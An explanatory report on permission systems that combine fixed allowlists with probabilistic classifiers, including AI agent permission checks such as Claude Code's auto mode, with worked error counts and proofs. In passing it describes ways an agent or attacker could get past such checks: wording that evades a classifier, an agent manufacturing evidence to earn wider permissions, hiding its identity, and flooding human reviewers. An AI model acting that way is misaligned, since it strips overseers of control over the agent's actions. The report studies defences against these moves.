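# Default-deny permission systems that use probabilistic classifiers

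## Permission systems, classifiers and their two kinds of error

A permission system decides whether to allow a requested action, such as a person opening a file or a program querying a database. Computer scientists call this access control, or authorization. They distinguish it from authentication, which establishes who is asking, because a system can confirm a user's identity and still refuse the request.

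In Portland State University's student material *Access Control and Authorization*, a request consists of a subject (a person, program or service account) asking to perform an operation (read, write or delete) on an object (a file or database row). Many systems also consider the circumstances. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) treats a request as a set of attributes of the subject, object, operation and environment. A rule based on these attributes might let employees open a file if it belongs to their department and they are using a company-managed device during business hours.

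The policy is the whole set of rules, and it yields a decision for each request, normally to allow or refuse it. Some designs have more than two possible decisions. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati use five (permit, monitor, temporary, deny and escalate) and group them by whether they grant access. Escalation is grouped with denial because the requester does not yet have access.

Permission rules are only as reliable as the checkpoint that enforces them, called a reference monitor. Portland State University lists three requirements for it: every request must pass through it, the requester must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for someone to analyse. Many well-known security holes violate the first requirement. An attacker finds a route to the file that skips the check, so even good rules are never applied.

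The rest of this report uses one example. A company has an assistant, built on a language model, that can email documents to people outside the company. The policy's only rule is that the assistant may send a document outside the company if the document is public. The assistant is the subject, sending is the operation, the document is the object, and the checkpoint sits between the assistant and the mail server. The hard part is determining which documents are public.

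### Default deny

Few policies cover every possible request, so a designer has to choose what happens when no rule applies. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended denying access unless a rule permits it, a principle that universities still teach. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. It is now usually called default deny.

They reasoned that in a large system some objects will get too little thought. When the rules list what is permitted, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed because somebody can't do their work. But a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

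Suppose the company writes its rule for the assistant as a list of folders. An allowlist names the folders whose contents the assistant may send out, such as Press and Manuals. A denylist names the folders whose contents it may not send out, such as Payroll and Contracts. If the finance team creates a folder called Acquisition and nobody updates the list, the assistant can send nothing from it under the allowlist. Under the denylist it can send everything in it to anyone, and nobody sees a sign of trouble in an ordinary working day because every email arrives. If marketing instead creates a Brochures folder for the public and forgets to add it to the allowlist, the company learns of the mistake within the hour, when a salesperson complains that the assistant won't send a brochure.

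Forgotten entries are a practical worry with lists of dangerous things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission system for Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs commands on a user's machine. When the user switches on auto mode, the software drops any of the user's own allow rules that are known to let arbitrary code run. This relies on a list of dangerous rules, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

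Default deny only covers requests that no rule addresses, hence the word "tends" in the argument above. It doesn't protect against a wrong entry in the allowlist. If someone drags the confidential price list into the Press folder, the allowlist permits its release. This limit matters a great deal once the system includes a classifier, because the classifier's output can be what satisfies an allow rule.

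### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts items into categories. It learns from training examples that people have usually sorted already, and it sometimes makes mistakes without any sign that it has.

Organizations turn to classifiers mostly because they have too much material for people to review. Under a US executive order, classified records of permanent historical value are declassified after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption, so the US Department of State has a new batch of diplomatic cables to review every year. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) calls purely human review of the growing number of cables "unsustainable". The department trained a classifier on its reviewers' past decisions. By June 2024 the classifier had processed 450,000 cables, and the department reported that the amount people had to review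 had fallen by 80%. The American Historical Association's account of the pilot cautions that the algorithm does not understand the information it sorts.

The other reason is the variety of cases. In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the rules with a neural network. They argued that administrators must work out which attributes matter before they can write rules, and that those rules do badly on users and resources nobody considered when writing them. In data on employee access at Amazon, people with very similar records often had entirely different access, so a rule set that matched the real decisions would be extremely long. In one of the two Amazon datasets, some users with identical attributes had different permissions. No rule or classifier could reproduce those differences from the attributes alone, which is one reason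 to expect some wrong answers however good the model becomes.

Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a category, and someone must set a threshold, the cut-off at which the system acts on that score. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for the State Department's cables. Each cable gets a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means it resembles cables that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means it resembles cables that they kept exempt. The department set two thresholds, so the model declassifies cables below 0.10, exempts those above 0.90, and sends the rest to a person. On the first pass through the cables of 1998, 39% fell in the middle band. Reviewers then checked a 2.5% sample of the confident decisions, the team retrained the model, and the band shrank to 8%.

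Nobi and colleagues used a single threshold with no middle band. Their network outputs a probability that the user should have a given permission, and the system grants the permission if the probability is above 0.5 and withholds it if it is below.

### Where the classifier enters

The cable classifier labels things in advance. A company could do the same with its documents by running a classifier over the store every night and labeling each file "public" or "confidential". The checkpoint would then test the label when the assistant tries to send something. The rule stays fixed and simple. A wrong label affects every request for that document until somebody corrects it, but people can inspect labels before anything depends on them.

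Claude Code's auto mode checks each action as it comes up. A fixed allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and edits inside the user's project also pass. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that decides whether to block it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that auto mode is now the default setting and explains that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel (people also tire of approving things). The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) cites several earlier proposals in which a trained model grants or denies each access request. Such a classifier can take account of the recipient and the occasion, which a label on a document cannot capture, but it has to be right at the moment of the request because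 nobody can check its answers first.

A model can also be used earlier, to write the policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents. Five predict the policy from context, such as the user's query, without the user explicitly specifying it. Six let users write permissions in ordinary language, which then has to be converted into an enforceable form. A misreading at this stage can become a rule that even a perfectly working checkpoint will enforce.

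### False permissions and false denials

Wherever the classifier sits, the system as a whole can make two kinds of error. A false permission occurs when the system allows a request it should have refused, as when the assistant emails the confidential price list to a customer. A false denial occurs when the system refuses a request it should have allowed, as when the assistant will not send last week's press release. If T is the set of requests the correct policy allows and A is the set the system actually allows, the false permissions are the members of A outside T, and the false denials are the members of T outside A.

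Suppose the company's classifier scores each document by how likely it is to be public, and the assistant may send any document that scores above a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

| Document | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | public | 0.98 |
| Product manual | public | 0.91 |
| Draft price list | confidential | 0.84 |
| Published conference slides | public | 0.62 |
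| Salary sheet | confidential | 0.08 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the system releases the price list, which is a false permission. At 0.9, it withholds the price list, but it also withholds the slides, which is a false denial. No threshold sorts all five correctly, because the price list scores higher than the slides. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

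A threshold of 0.99 would rule out false permissions here by refusing everything. A system can also end up refusing everything by accident. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati point out that when permitted requests are the minority, an automatic procedure for extracting rules can produce a set that denies every request, and that in a security setting this result looks plausible enough to go unnoticed. A low count of false permissions therefore means little without the count of false denials.

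The two error rates also have different denominators. The false-permission rate is the share of requests deserving refusal that the system allows, and the false-denial rate is the share of requests deserving permission that it refuses. If the company holds 9,000 confidential documents and 1,000 public ones, and the assistant tries to send each of them once, a false-permission rate of 1% releases 90 confidential documents and a false-denial rate of 9% withholds 90 public ones. The system makes the same number of each mistake, even though one rate is nine times the other. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. This classifier is right 98.2% of the time, and one that labeled every document confidential would withhold all the public ones and still be right 90% of the time.

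### What "positive" means

Most papers use the statistical terms false positive and false negative, which are easy to misread here because authors differ on which outcome counts as positive. Nobi and colleagues count a grant of access as positive, while Anthropic counts a block. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), who trained classifiers on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, were looking for secrets, so they counted a classified cable as positive.

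| Source | A "positive" is | Name for a false permission | Name for a false denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobi and colleagues | access granted | false positive | false negative |
| Anthropic | action blocked | false negative | false positive |
| Souza and colleagues | a classified cable | false negative | false positive |
| Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati | (names the errors directly) | false permit | false non-grant |

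A reader who applies one paper's convention to another will get the main result backwards. On most of their balanced datasets, Nobi and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.05 and a true-positive rate above 0.95. This means the network allowed fewer than 5% of the requests it should have refused, and refused fewer than 5% of those it should have allowed. Under Anthropic's convention, the first figure would instead measure wrongful refusals, which are only a nuisance. Souza and colleagues' model found 90% of the classified cables with under 11% false positives. That sounds strong for a search tool, but if the model decided which cables to make public, it would release one classified cable in ten.

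Scores can also run in opposite directions. A high score favours access in the network of Nobi and colleagues, so raising the threshold makes that system stricter. In the State Department's model a high score favours secrecy, so raising the lower threshold from 0.10 would release more.

Both definitions also presuppose a correct answer, which in practice comes from people. In a second quality check on the 1998 cables, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the machine's declassifications in their sample but only 58.1% of its exemptions. (These are shares of what the machine released or withheld, so they are not the two rates defined above.) Stehle and colleagues traced the low figure to a misinterpretation of the declassification guidance, which they resolved by going over the policy again with the reviewers. At least some of the apparent false denials were therefore human errors. The company with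 the assistant would have the same difficulty with a press release under embargo until Thursday. On Tuesday, one careful employee might label it public and another confidential.

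## Designs in which a classifier can only remove permission

A company can limit the effect of its classifier's mistakes by choosing how the checkpoint combines the classifier's answer with the fixed rules. Suppose the company with the email assistant keeps its allowlist of two folders, Press and Manuals, and also trains a classifier to flag documents that look confidential. The allowlist sets a ceiling, which is the set of requests that fixed, checked rules could allow. The checkpoint can now use both whether a document is in a listed folder and whether the classifier flags it.

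A permission system with a ceiling and a classifier could use them in three ways to decide which of an assistant's requests pass. In design A, the classifier alone decides, and any request it does not flag passes. In design B, a request passes only if it is inside the ceiling and the classifier does not flag it. In design C, a request passes if it is inside the ceiling or the classifier does not flag it. In code, B and C may differ by a single word, "and" or "or".

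### Three designs with the same classifier

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 requests, of which the correct policy refuses 200. The ceiling excludes 180 of those 200, along with 300 legitimate requests, such as those for brochures in a folder that nobody added to the list. The 20 bad requests left inside the ceiling might be for price lists that someone moved into the Press folder. The classifier misses 10% of the bad requests and flags 2% of the 9,800 good ones. Assume for now that these rates are the same inside and outside the ceiling.

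Design A allows the 20 of 200 bad requests that the classifier misses, and refuses 196 good ones. Design B allows a request only if it passes both checks. Only 20 bad requests are inside the ceiling, and the classifier misses 2 of them, so B allows 2. It refuses 490 good requests, made up of the 300 outside the ceiling and 2% of the 9,500 inside it. Design C allows 38 bad requests, made up of all 20 inside the ceiling and the 18 outside it that the classifier misses. It refuses only the 6 good requests that fail both checks.

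| Design | False permissions | False denials | False permissions if the classifier flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifier alone | 20 | 196 | 200 |
| B: both must approve | 2 | 490 | 20 |
| C: either may approve | 38 | 6 | 200 |
| Ceiling alone, no classifier | 20 | 300 | 20 |

A classifier might stop flagging anything because an engineer loads the wrong threshold, and an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can have much the same effect. Designs A and C then allow all 200 bad requests. Design B allows 20, as many as it would without the classifier.

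B's figure of 2 rests on the generous assumption that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to which requests are inside the ceiling. If an employee files a price list under Press because it looks like a brochure, the classifier may well misclassify it for the same reason. B allows 20 bad requests if the 20 that the classifier misses are the same 20 that are inside the ceiling, and none if the two groups don't overlap, in which case C allows 40. The 2 is therefore an estimate, but B can't allow more than 20 bad requests, because the ceiling contains only 20.

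### Why the limit holds for any classifier

Let T again be the set of requests that the correct policy allows, K the ceiling, and P the set of requests that the classifier leaves unflagged. Design B allows the requests in both K and P, written K ∩ P. Its false permissions are the requests in K ∩ P that are outside T. Each of these is also in K and outside T, so the ceiling alone would also have wrongly allowed it.

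The argument holds for any P, so a classifier that is badly trained, out of date or under an attacker's control still adds no false permissions. If the ceiling contains only permissible requests, B grants no false permissions. Anyone who can get past the classifier can still make any impermissible requests the ceiling contains, so if it contains 20, all 20 remain available to them.

Design B denies a good request if either the ceiling excludes it or the classifier flags it, so a mistake by either component causes a false denial. In design C, a mistake by either component causes a false permission, and false denials occur only where both are wrong. C can still be reasonable when the fixed list contains only harmless actions. Claude Code's auto mode has this design, since its allowlist lets some actions through and the classifier can let through others. If the allowlisted actions really are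 harmless, every false permission comes from the classifier, as in design A, and the list only lets harmless actions skip a check that might wrongly deny them.

When a system narrows a request instead of refusing it, the narrowed request must allow only what the original request and the added restriction both allow. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint that sits between an AI agent and a company's databases and can tighten the agent's queries before passing them on. If the agent asks for records that are "in project X or assigned to me" and the checkpoint appends "and not confidential", many query languages will apply the restriction only to the second half. In this design, the checkpoint must therefore refuse the query unless it can establish that the restriction covers all of it. Removing a field from an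 update is also risky. Some systems leave the stored value alone when a field is missing and others change it, so the checkpoint may drop a field only where it knows that the omission is harmless.

### The same rule in Linux and in AI agents

Linux has used a version of design B for more than twenty years. In 2001 its developers wanted to let different security products plug into the kernel, the core of the operating system, without committing to any one of them. They argued over whether such a module should be able to grant access that the kernel would otherwise refuse. They settled on the design described in *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002), in which the kernel consults the module only when it is about to grant access, and the module may then deny that access.

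Their stated reason was simplicity. The kernel abandons many requests at the first error, so letting modules overturn refusals would have required changes in many more places. They made a limited exception for an existing mechanism that needed to override some failed checks of a user's identity. A 2023 article on the Linux development news site LWN, *Unprivileged BPF and authoritative security hooks*, gives another reason for the rule, that it kept security modules from introducing their own security holes. This is the argument about P, applied to code written by outsiders instead of to a classifier.

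The article reports that a developer named Nakryiko challenged the rule. He wanted modules to be able to give programs access to BPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel, even when those programs lacked the privilege the kernel requires. Paul Moore, who maintains the module framework, refused, saying that a module "cannot unilaterally grant access". Nakryiko replied that restriction alone would be more brittle. The kernel's privilege is coarse, so an administrator has to give a program all of it and then rely on the module to take most of it back. He preferred to leave every program without the privilege and list a few trusted exceptions.

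His objection applies to design B in general. The ceiling has to include everything that anyone may legitimately need, so each complaint about a false denial is a reason to raise it, and a high ceiling protects little when the classifier fails. The maintainers answered that he should revise the kernel's own check. In design B, this means that an exception belongs in the ceiling, where people check it, and that the component that may only restrict should not be able to create one.

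Several designs for AI agents now follow the same rule. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the maximum permissions, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow them. Both policies are written rules, and the proof that the agent's policy cannot widen the owner's is a longer version of the one above. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) uses a trained classifier to narrow permissions, so an attacker who manipulates it can at worst obtain what the agent's role already permits.

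Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, explain most fully what the rule does and doesn't guarantee. Their system reads the user's request and produces a short-lived certificate stating what kinds of action the request justifies. If the user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate covers reading and summarising, and the system hides the bulk-export tool from the agent even though the agent's credentials would permit an export. A classifier may write the certificate, and Zhu and Wang assume that it will sometimes make mistakes. Every action must also pass the organization's standing policy, so even a wrong certificate can't authorize an action that the policy refuses.

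### What remains inside the ceiling

An action can comply with the standing policy and still exceed the user's request. If the classifier misreads "summarise this month's records" and issues a certificate that includes exporting them, the export goes ahead, because the standing policy allows exports, since some jobs need them. Zhu and Wang prove separately that the system keeps to what the user asked for, but this proof also assumes that the certificate is no broader than the real request and that the system never underestimates what an action will do. Both assumptions can fail, and a classifier's confidence score does not establish either of them.

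In trials with language models running the whole process, the system executed no unsafe action, but at rates between 9% and 27% it accepted authority that the user's request did not justify. Every such case was a draft that had not been carried out. All of the accepted authority was within the standing policy, so the first guarantee held throughout.

A ceiling can also take the form of a short list of things that are always forbidden, with the classifier free to decide the rest. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati analyse this arrangement. A small piece of fixed code, which they call a shield, examines each request after the classifier has given its answer. If the request is on the forbidden list, the shield refuses it. Otherwise it passes on the classifier's answer unchanged. This is design B with a very high ceiling, namely everything not on the list. For requests on the list, the classifier's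 answer makes no difference. For bad requests that the list omits, the false-permission rate is exactly what it would be without the shield, and the company is back with the denylist that forgot the Acquisition folder. (Hand-written lists of this kind also tend to refuse requests that the policy grants, as their audit of such rules found.)

They also calculate the effect of giving the shield wrong information about a request. If the shield misses one in every thousand requests on the list, perhaps because a database holds the wrong department for some users, then at most 0.1% of the requests on the list can get through. The figure reaches 0.1% only if the classifier approves every request the shield missed. The opposite mistake, wrongly treating a request as being on the list, can only cause refusals.

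The trusted base is the set of components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Here it consists of the shield's code, the forbidden list, the attribute store and the path from the shield to the action. It does not include the classifier. It also excludes any statistical filter placed ahead of the shield, because the shield runs last and can refuse whatever the filter let through.

### Adding entries through a verifier

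Under Design B alone, the ceiling excludes 300 of the company's legitimate requests, and a classifier that can only remove permission can't approve them. Design C let the classifier approve them directly, but this also led to false permissions.

Layers that can only veto cannot implement a rule that accepts either of two credentials. A reader commenting on the LWN article gave the example of a campus building that should open to a student's key card or an emergency worker's code. The reader proposed requiring at least one explicit approval and no denials. Such a system stays safe with any number of approving components, provided that none of them ever approves something it shouldn't. A classifier cannot meet that condition, but a verifier might. A verifier is a separate check whose acceptance is meant to guarantee that a request is permissible, and it is sound if it never accepts a request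 the policy should refuse.

The classifier can then propose allowlist entries but not approve them. Each night it searches the company's store for documents outside Press and Manuals that look public. The verifier compares each one, byte for byte, with the files that the company's website already serves to anyone, and adds it to the allowlist if it finds an exact match. It adds the published conference slides but not the draft price list, no matter how much the list resembles a brochure. It can't add the embargoed press release until the website publishes it on Thursday.

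The proof that this is safe uses induction, which means showing that a statement is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. Let S₀ be the starting allowlist and Sₙ the allowlist after n proposals.

1. At the start, every entry in S₀ is permissible, so S₀ is contained in T.
2. Suppose that Sₙ is contained in T and the classifier proposes a new entry x. If the verifier refuses x, the list does not change. If the verifier accepts x, then x is in T because the verifier is sound, so the enlarged list is still contained in T.
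3. Therefore the list is contained in T after any number of proposals.

As with design B, the argument does not depend on the classifier's quality. Even a random or hostile source of proposals could not put a bad entry on the list. A poor classifier makes the verifier spend time on bad proposals and misses good ones, which leaves the list shorter than it could have been.

In the worked example, the classifier leaves 294 of the 300 good requests outside the ceiling and 18 of the 180 bad ones unflagged. Suppose it proposes all 312, and the verifier can confirm 200 of the good ones and accepts none of the bad. False denials fall from 490 to 290, and false permissions stay at 2. The 94 good proposals that the verifier could not confirm remain refused. If the verifier repeated the classifier's judgement, it would accept all 312, and there would be 20 false permissions and 196 false denials, the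 same as in design A, which uses the classifier alone.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the starting list is correct. Verifying additions does not remove existing mistakes, so a price list that is in the Press folder on the first day stays available until somebody moves it. If the starting list contains mistakes, the proof shows only that the number of bad entries never grows.

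The verifier must also be sound, and its soundness must not depend on the classifier. Such dependence is easy to introduce by accident. For example, a verifier that checks whether a document carries a "public" tag is not independent if the classifier wrote the tag. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an AI agent earns wider permissions by showing evidence of good performance. It warns that this fails as a security control whenever the agent can manufacture the evidence. It proposes a fixed ceiling on the permissions an agent can earn, which only a fresh grant from the user can raise. Some permissions below the ceiling may also stay out of reach, because an agent that is not allowed to run tests, for example, cannot produce a record of passing them.

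A verifier that is accurate but not perfect weakens the proof more than one would expect from its error rate. Because the list keeps what it accepts, the proposer needs to get a bad proposal through only once. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals, and the proposer submits 20 slightly altered versions, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 64%.

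The checkpoint must examine every request, and the system must then use exactly what the checkpoint examined. If the allowlist records a file's name and someone later replaces the contents, the assistant can send a document that no verifier has seen. Recording a fingerprint of the contents avoids this. Wright and colleagues handled a similar problem in Linux by placing the check after the kernel has worked out which object a request refers to and just before it uses that object, so that nobody can swap the object in between.

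Full coverage is hard to achieve for AI agents. Millstone and colleagues point out that hiding a tool from an agent's menu isn't enough if the agent can still call it. A checkpoint also needs information about what the data passing through it means. They cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Only 234 of the tools had a declared output structure. For the rest, someone has to describe the structure before a rule can refer to particular fields, and then keep the description accurate.

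Finally, the proof treats T as fixed, but in practice it changes. For example, the company may discover that its conference slides contain a customer's confidential figures and take them off the website. The entry for the slides was permissible when the verifier accepted it but no longer is, even though nobody made a mistake in the permission system. The company must withdraw entries when the facts behind them change, either by repeating the verifier's check at each request or by removing the entry when the website changes.

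*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent for it has lapsed, usually without any mechanism detecting this. Expiry dates are a partial remedy. In *AgentCap* (2026), a permission system for agents, each grant has a lifetime and a budget, and the policy can revoke grants when trust in an agent falls below a set level. Zhu and Wang's certificates also expire, and their full design ties each one to a particular version of the standing policy and the list of tools. An entry that expires after a day can still be wrong for most of that day, but it disappears even if nobody notices that the facts have changed. Expiring too soon causes a false denial.

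### Crashes and confident mistakes

Every design with a classifier also needs a rule for when the classifier gives no answer. A system that refuses in that case is said to fail closed. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes such a system, which aims to stop programmers from pasting passwords, customer data or unreleased plans into AI coding assistants. Before each message reaches the assistant, a language model reads it alongside a plain-text policy and decides whether to allow it, block it or mark it for review.

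PolicyGuard is designed to block the message in four cases:

- the classifier does not respond in time, by default within 10 seconds;
- its response is not in the required format or contains no recognised decision;
- the connection to the classifier fails, for example because of a network or login error;
- the response contains a decision value that the system doesn't recognise.

Park and colleagues use "ambiguous output" for the last case, in which the form of the classifier's answer is ambiguous. A message that is hard to judge can still receive a clear "allow". Park and colleagues justify blocking in all four cases on the grounds that a leaked secret cannot be recalled, whereas a blocked message only inconveniences the programmer.

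In each case the surrounding software can detect the failure without examining the message, but it cannot detect a well-formed answer that is wrong. In a test on 927 synthetic messages, PolicyGuard wrongly allowed 13 of the 368 sensitive ones, a false-permission rate of 3.5%, and blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones. Five of the 13 referred to a credential without quoting it, such as an instruction to use the production key from the vault. Four contained confidential business information that nobody had marked as confidential.

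Park and colleagues also ran the same policy on other models, and the results show how little the form of an answer reveals about its correctness. (They count a message marked for review as stopped.)

| Model | Answers in the correct format | Sensitive messages wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 35.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 10.3% |
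| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 13.6% |

Ministral and Claude Haiku never produced a malformed answer, but they allowed about three and four times as many sensitive messages, respectively, as the main model. A fail-closed rule could not have caught these errors because each was a well-formed "allow".

The main model returned 93 answers in the wrong format. Under the stated rule, the system should have blocked all 93 messages, but Park and colleagues report that it used a fallback method to extract a decision from these answers. The fallback was probably meant to limit false denials. If harmless messages made up the same share of the 93 as of the whole test, strict blocking would have refused roughly 55 more harmless messages and raised the false-denial rate from 3% to about 13%. But a fallback that can turn a malformed answer into an "allow" is an exception to failing closed, and it adds the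 code that interprets malformed answers to the trusted base.

PolicyGuard is design A with a fail-closed wrapper and no ceiling, so nothing blocks a confident mistake by the classifier. In the worked example, if a classifier behind such a wrapper crashes, A and B both produce 0 false permissions and 9,800 false denials until someone repairs it. If the classifier keeps running but labels everything "fine", A produces 200 false permissions and B produces 20. A system therefore needs both the wrapper to handle crashes and the ceiling to limit the damage from confident mistakes.

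A system built on design B must also define what happens when a restriction is missing. Zhu and Wang's system refuses the action or asks the user to clarify if the certificate is missing, invalid or expired, and never falls back on the standing policy alone. Millstone and colleagues' system refuses when it cannot load or evaluate a policy, but an agent with no registered policy gets every permission within the ceiling set by the data's owner. An agent that could hide its identity would therefore gain permissions, so Millstone and colleagues require the platform to attach the identity outside the agent's control.

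Confidence scores can catch some mistakes when the classifier is unsure. Zhu and Wang, for example, send low-confidence requests back to the user for clarification and allow immediate execution only when confidence is high and risk is low. Many such rules would still let through the draft price list, which scored 0.84 for being public, well above the published slides. Planted test documents could show that a classifier has stopped flagging anything, but not that it is wrong about one price list.

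### Sending the decision to a person

A system can hold a flagged request and ask a person whether to allow it, instead of refusing it outright. The delay is safe because the request isn't carried out while it waits, but the safety of the final outcome depends on what the person does.

Suppose design B sends every flagged request inside the ceiling to a reviewer. In the worked example, the reviewer receives 208 requests, 18 bad and 190 good. A reviewer who judges them all correctly releases the 190 and stops the 18, leaving 2 false permissions and 300 false denials. A reviewer who approves everything releases all 208, leaving 20 false permissions, the same as with no classifier. In design A, the reviewer would receive 376 requests, and approving them all would result in 200 false permissions. In either design, a careless reviewer does no more damage than a failed classifier, but design B's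 ceiling limits how much damage either can do.

This holds only if the reviewer's approval cannot exceed the ceiling. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a held request can proceed only if an authorized person approves it through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. The approval applies only to the exact request that the system held, so the agent can't obtain approval for one email and send another. The approval cannot overturn a refusal by the data's owner, and the system refuses the request if no decision arrives before the deadline. The software they released implements only the first part, holding the request without sending it. They describe the rest as part of their production system, which they did not evaluate.

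Zhu and Wang also list as a threat an attacker who floods reviewers with plausible drafts until they approve without reading. They therefore count an unjustified draft as authority granted by the system even before anyone approves it, and they recommend limiting how many drafts an agent can create. The drafts in their trials, which occurred at rates of 9% to 27%, were harmless only as long as nobody approved them.

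A person can also verify new entries on the allowlist. The proof by induction still applies, but the trusted base now includes the person, who must establish independently that the document is public. How reliably people do this is an empirical question. If the person approves an entry after only glancing at the classifier's label, they are repeating the classifier's judgement, and the system reverts to design A.

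## Why a checkable allowlist must refuse some safe requests

The verifier in the company's system can easily compare a document with the files on a website, because the comparison always ends in a yes or a no. Checking a request to run a program is much harder. Suppose the assistant writes a script to assemble the monthly sales report and asks to run it. A script must never send a confidential document outside the company, and a gatekeeper has to judge from the code, before the script runs, whether it would. No gatekeeper can judge every possible script correctly, so one that never allows an unsafe script must refuse some safe ones or never finish checking them. Better checking can reduce these false denials but can't eliminate them.

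### What running a program can confirm

Suppose the company runs the script in a sealed test environment and the script sends the salary sheet at step 312. This proves a violation, which anyone can confirm by running the script for 312 steps again. A record of a million steps without a forbidden email doesn't prove that the script complies, because it might send one at the next step. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds on this asymmetry. For a rule of the form "never do X", a finite record can prove any violation, but no kind of finite record can prove compliance for every program that complies. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, though most of the ideas it uses are much older.

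Longer tests catch more unsafe programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine, and about 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Among the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none of the unsafe programs, whatever their length. But these programs were random, and someone who knows the length of the test can write a script that waits until the test is over to perform the forbidden operation.

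Reading a script's code can show that it is safe even when running it cannot. For example, a script that contains no instruction to send anything is safe, however long it runs. One might therefore hope that a clever enough reading would recognise every safe script.

### Solve this puzzle, then send the file

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the prediction would be wrong.

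A gatekeeper that recognised every safe script would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M. Think of it as searching for the solution to a puzzle, stopping if it finds one and otherwise running forever.
2. Write a script that runs M internally and sends the salary sheet if M stops. The script does nothing else that anyone outside can see.
3. This script is safe exactly when M never stops.
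4. Suppose a gatekeeper eventually approves every safe script and never approves an unsafe one. Give it the script, and run M separately at the same time. Either M stops or the gatekeeper approves the script, so one of the two events always reveals whether M stops.
5. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every M, so no such gatekeeper exists.

Pérez-Acle credits this construction to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. The puzzle can be, for example, Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A script could test the even numbers one after another and send the salary sheet if it finds an exception. Refusing this script is a false denial if the conjecture is true, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

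A system that requires a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a separate program can check in finite time, must still refuse some safe requests. A gatekeeper could try every possible certificate in turn, which would make it the gatekeeper in step 4. The argument also applies to a trained classifier, because a classifier is a program.

The company can't fix the list one complaint at a time either, because a sound list must omit infinitely many safe scripts. If it omitted only finitely many, someone could add them all by hand and complete it, which the argument rules out. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of the omitted scripts. It searches for a certificate that would get it approved, and sends the salary sheet if it finds one. If the gatekeeper is sound, no such certificate exists, so the script never sends anything and is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. The script's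 code is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own.

Some other rules are even harder to check, such as a rule that a script's published output must not depend on a secret. The company could run the script with two different secrets and compare the results, but if one run has published less than the other, there is no general way to tell whether it has finished or is just slow. For this rule, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. The same is true of a rule that a program must eventually answer every customer.

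### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the classical account of which policies a check can enforce before a program runs. The check can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no. For any other policy, the check must enforce something stricter. For example, to guarantee that programs eventually stop, it could accept only those that stop within 100 steps, but it would then refuse a harmless program that stops at step 101.

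Pérez-Acle adds that a gatekeeper may not need to admit everything permissible. Let P be the set of programs it may admit (the set called T in the earlier sections, not the classifier's unflagged requests). Let O be the smaller set it must admit, and A the set it does admit. The requirement is

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The right-hand side rules out false permissions, and the left-hand side limits false denials to programs that nobody promised to admit. A gatekeeper that always answers can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never answer for some programs, A only needs a procedure that eventually confirms every member and never confirms anything else. When O equals P, A must equal both, and the condition for a gatekeeper that always answers is the one Hamlen and colleagues found.

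For the company, O might contain the scripts that staff produce from one approved template, changing only the month and the sales region. The gatekeeper can recognise these by their form. It could also admit any script without a send command, provided there is no other way to send a file.

The promise can be too broad. If the company promises to run every safe script that a manager marks "urgent", no suitable A exists, because managers could mark any safe script urgent and the gatekeeper would again have to recognise every safe script.

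### How much a simple list gives up

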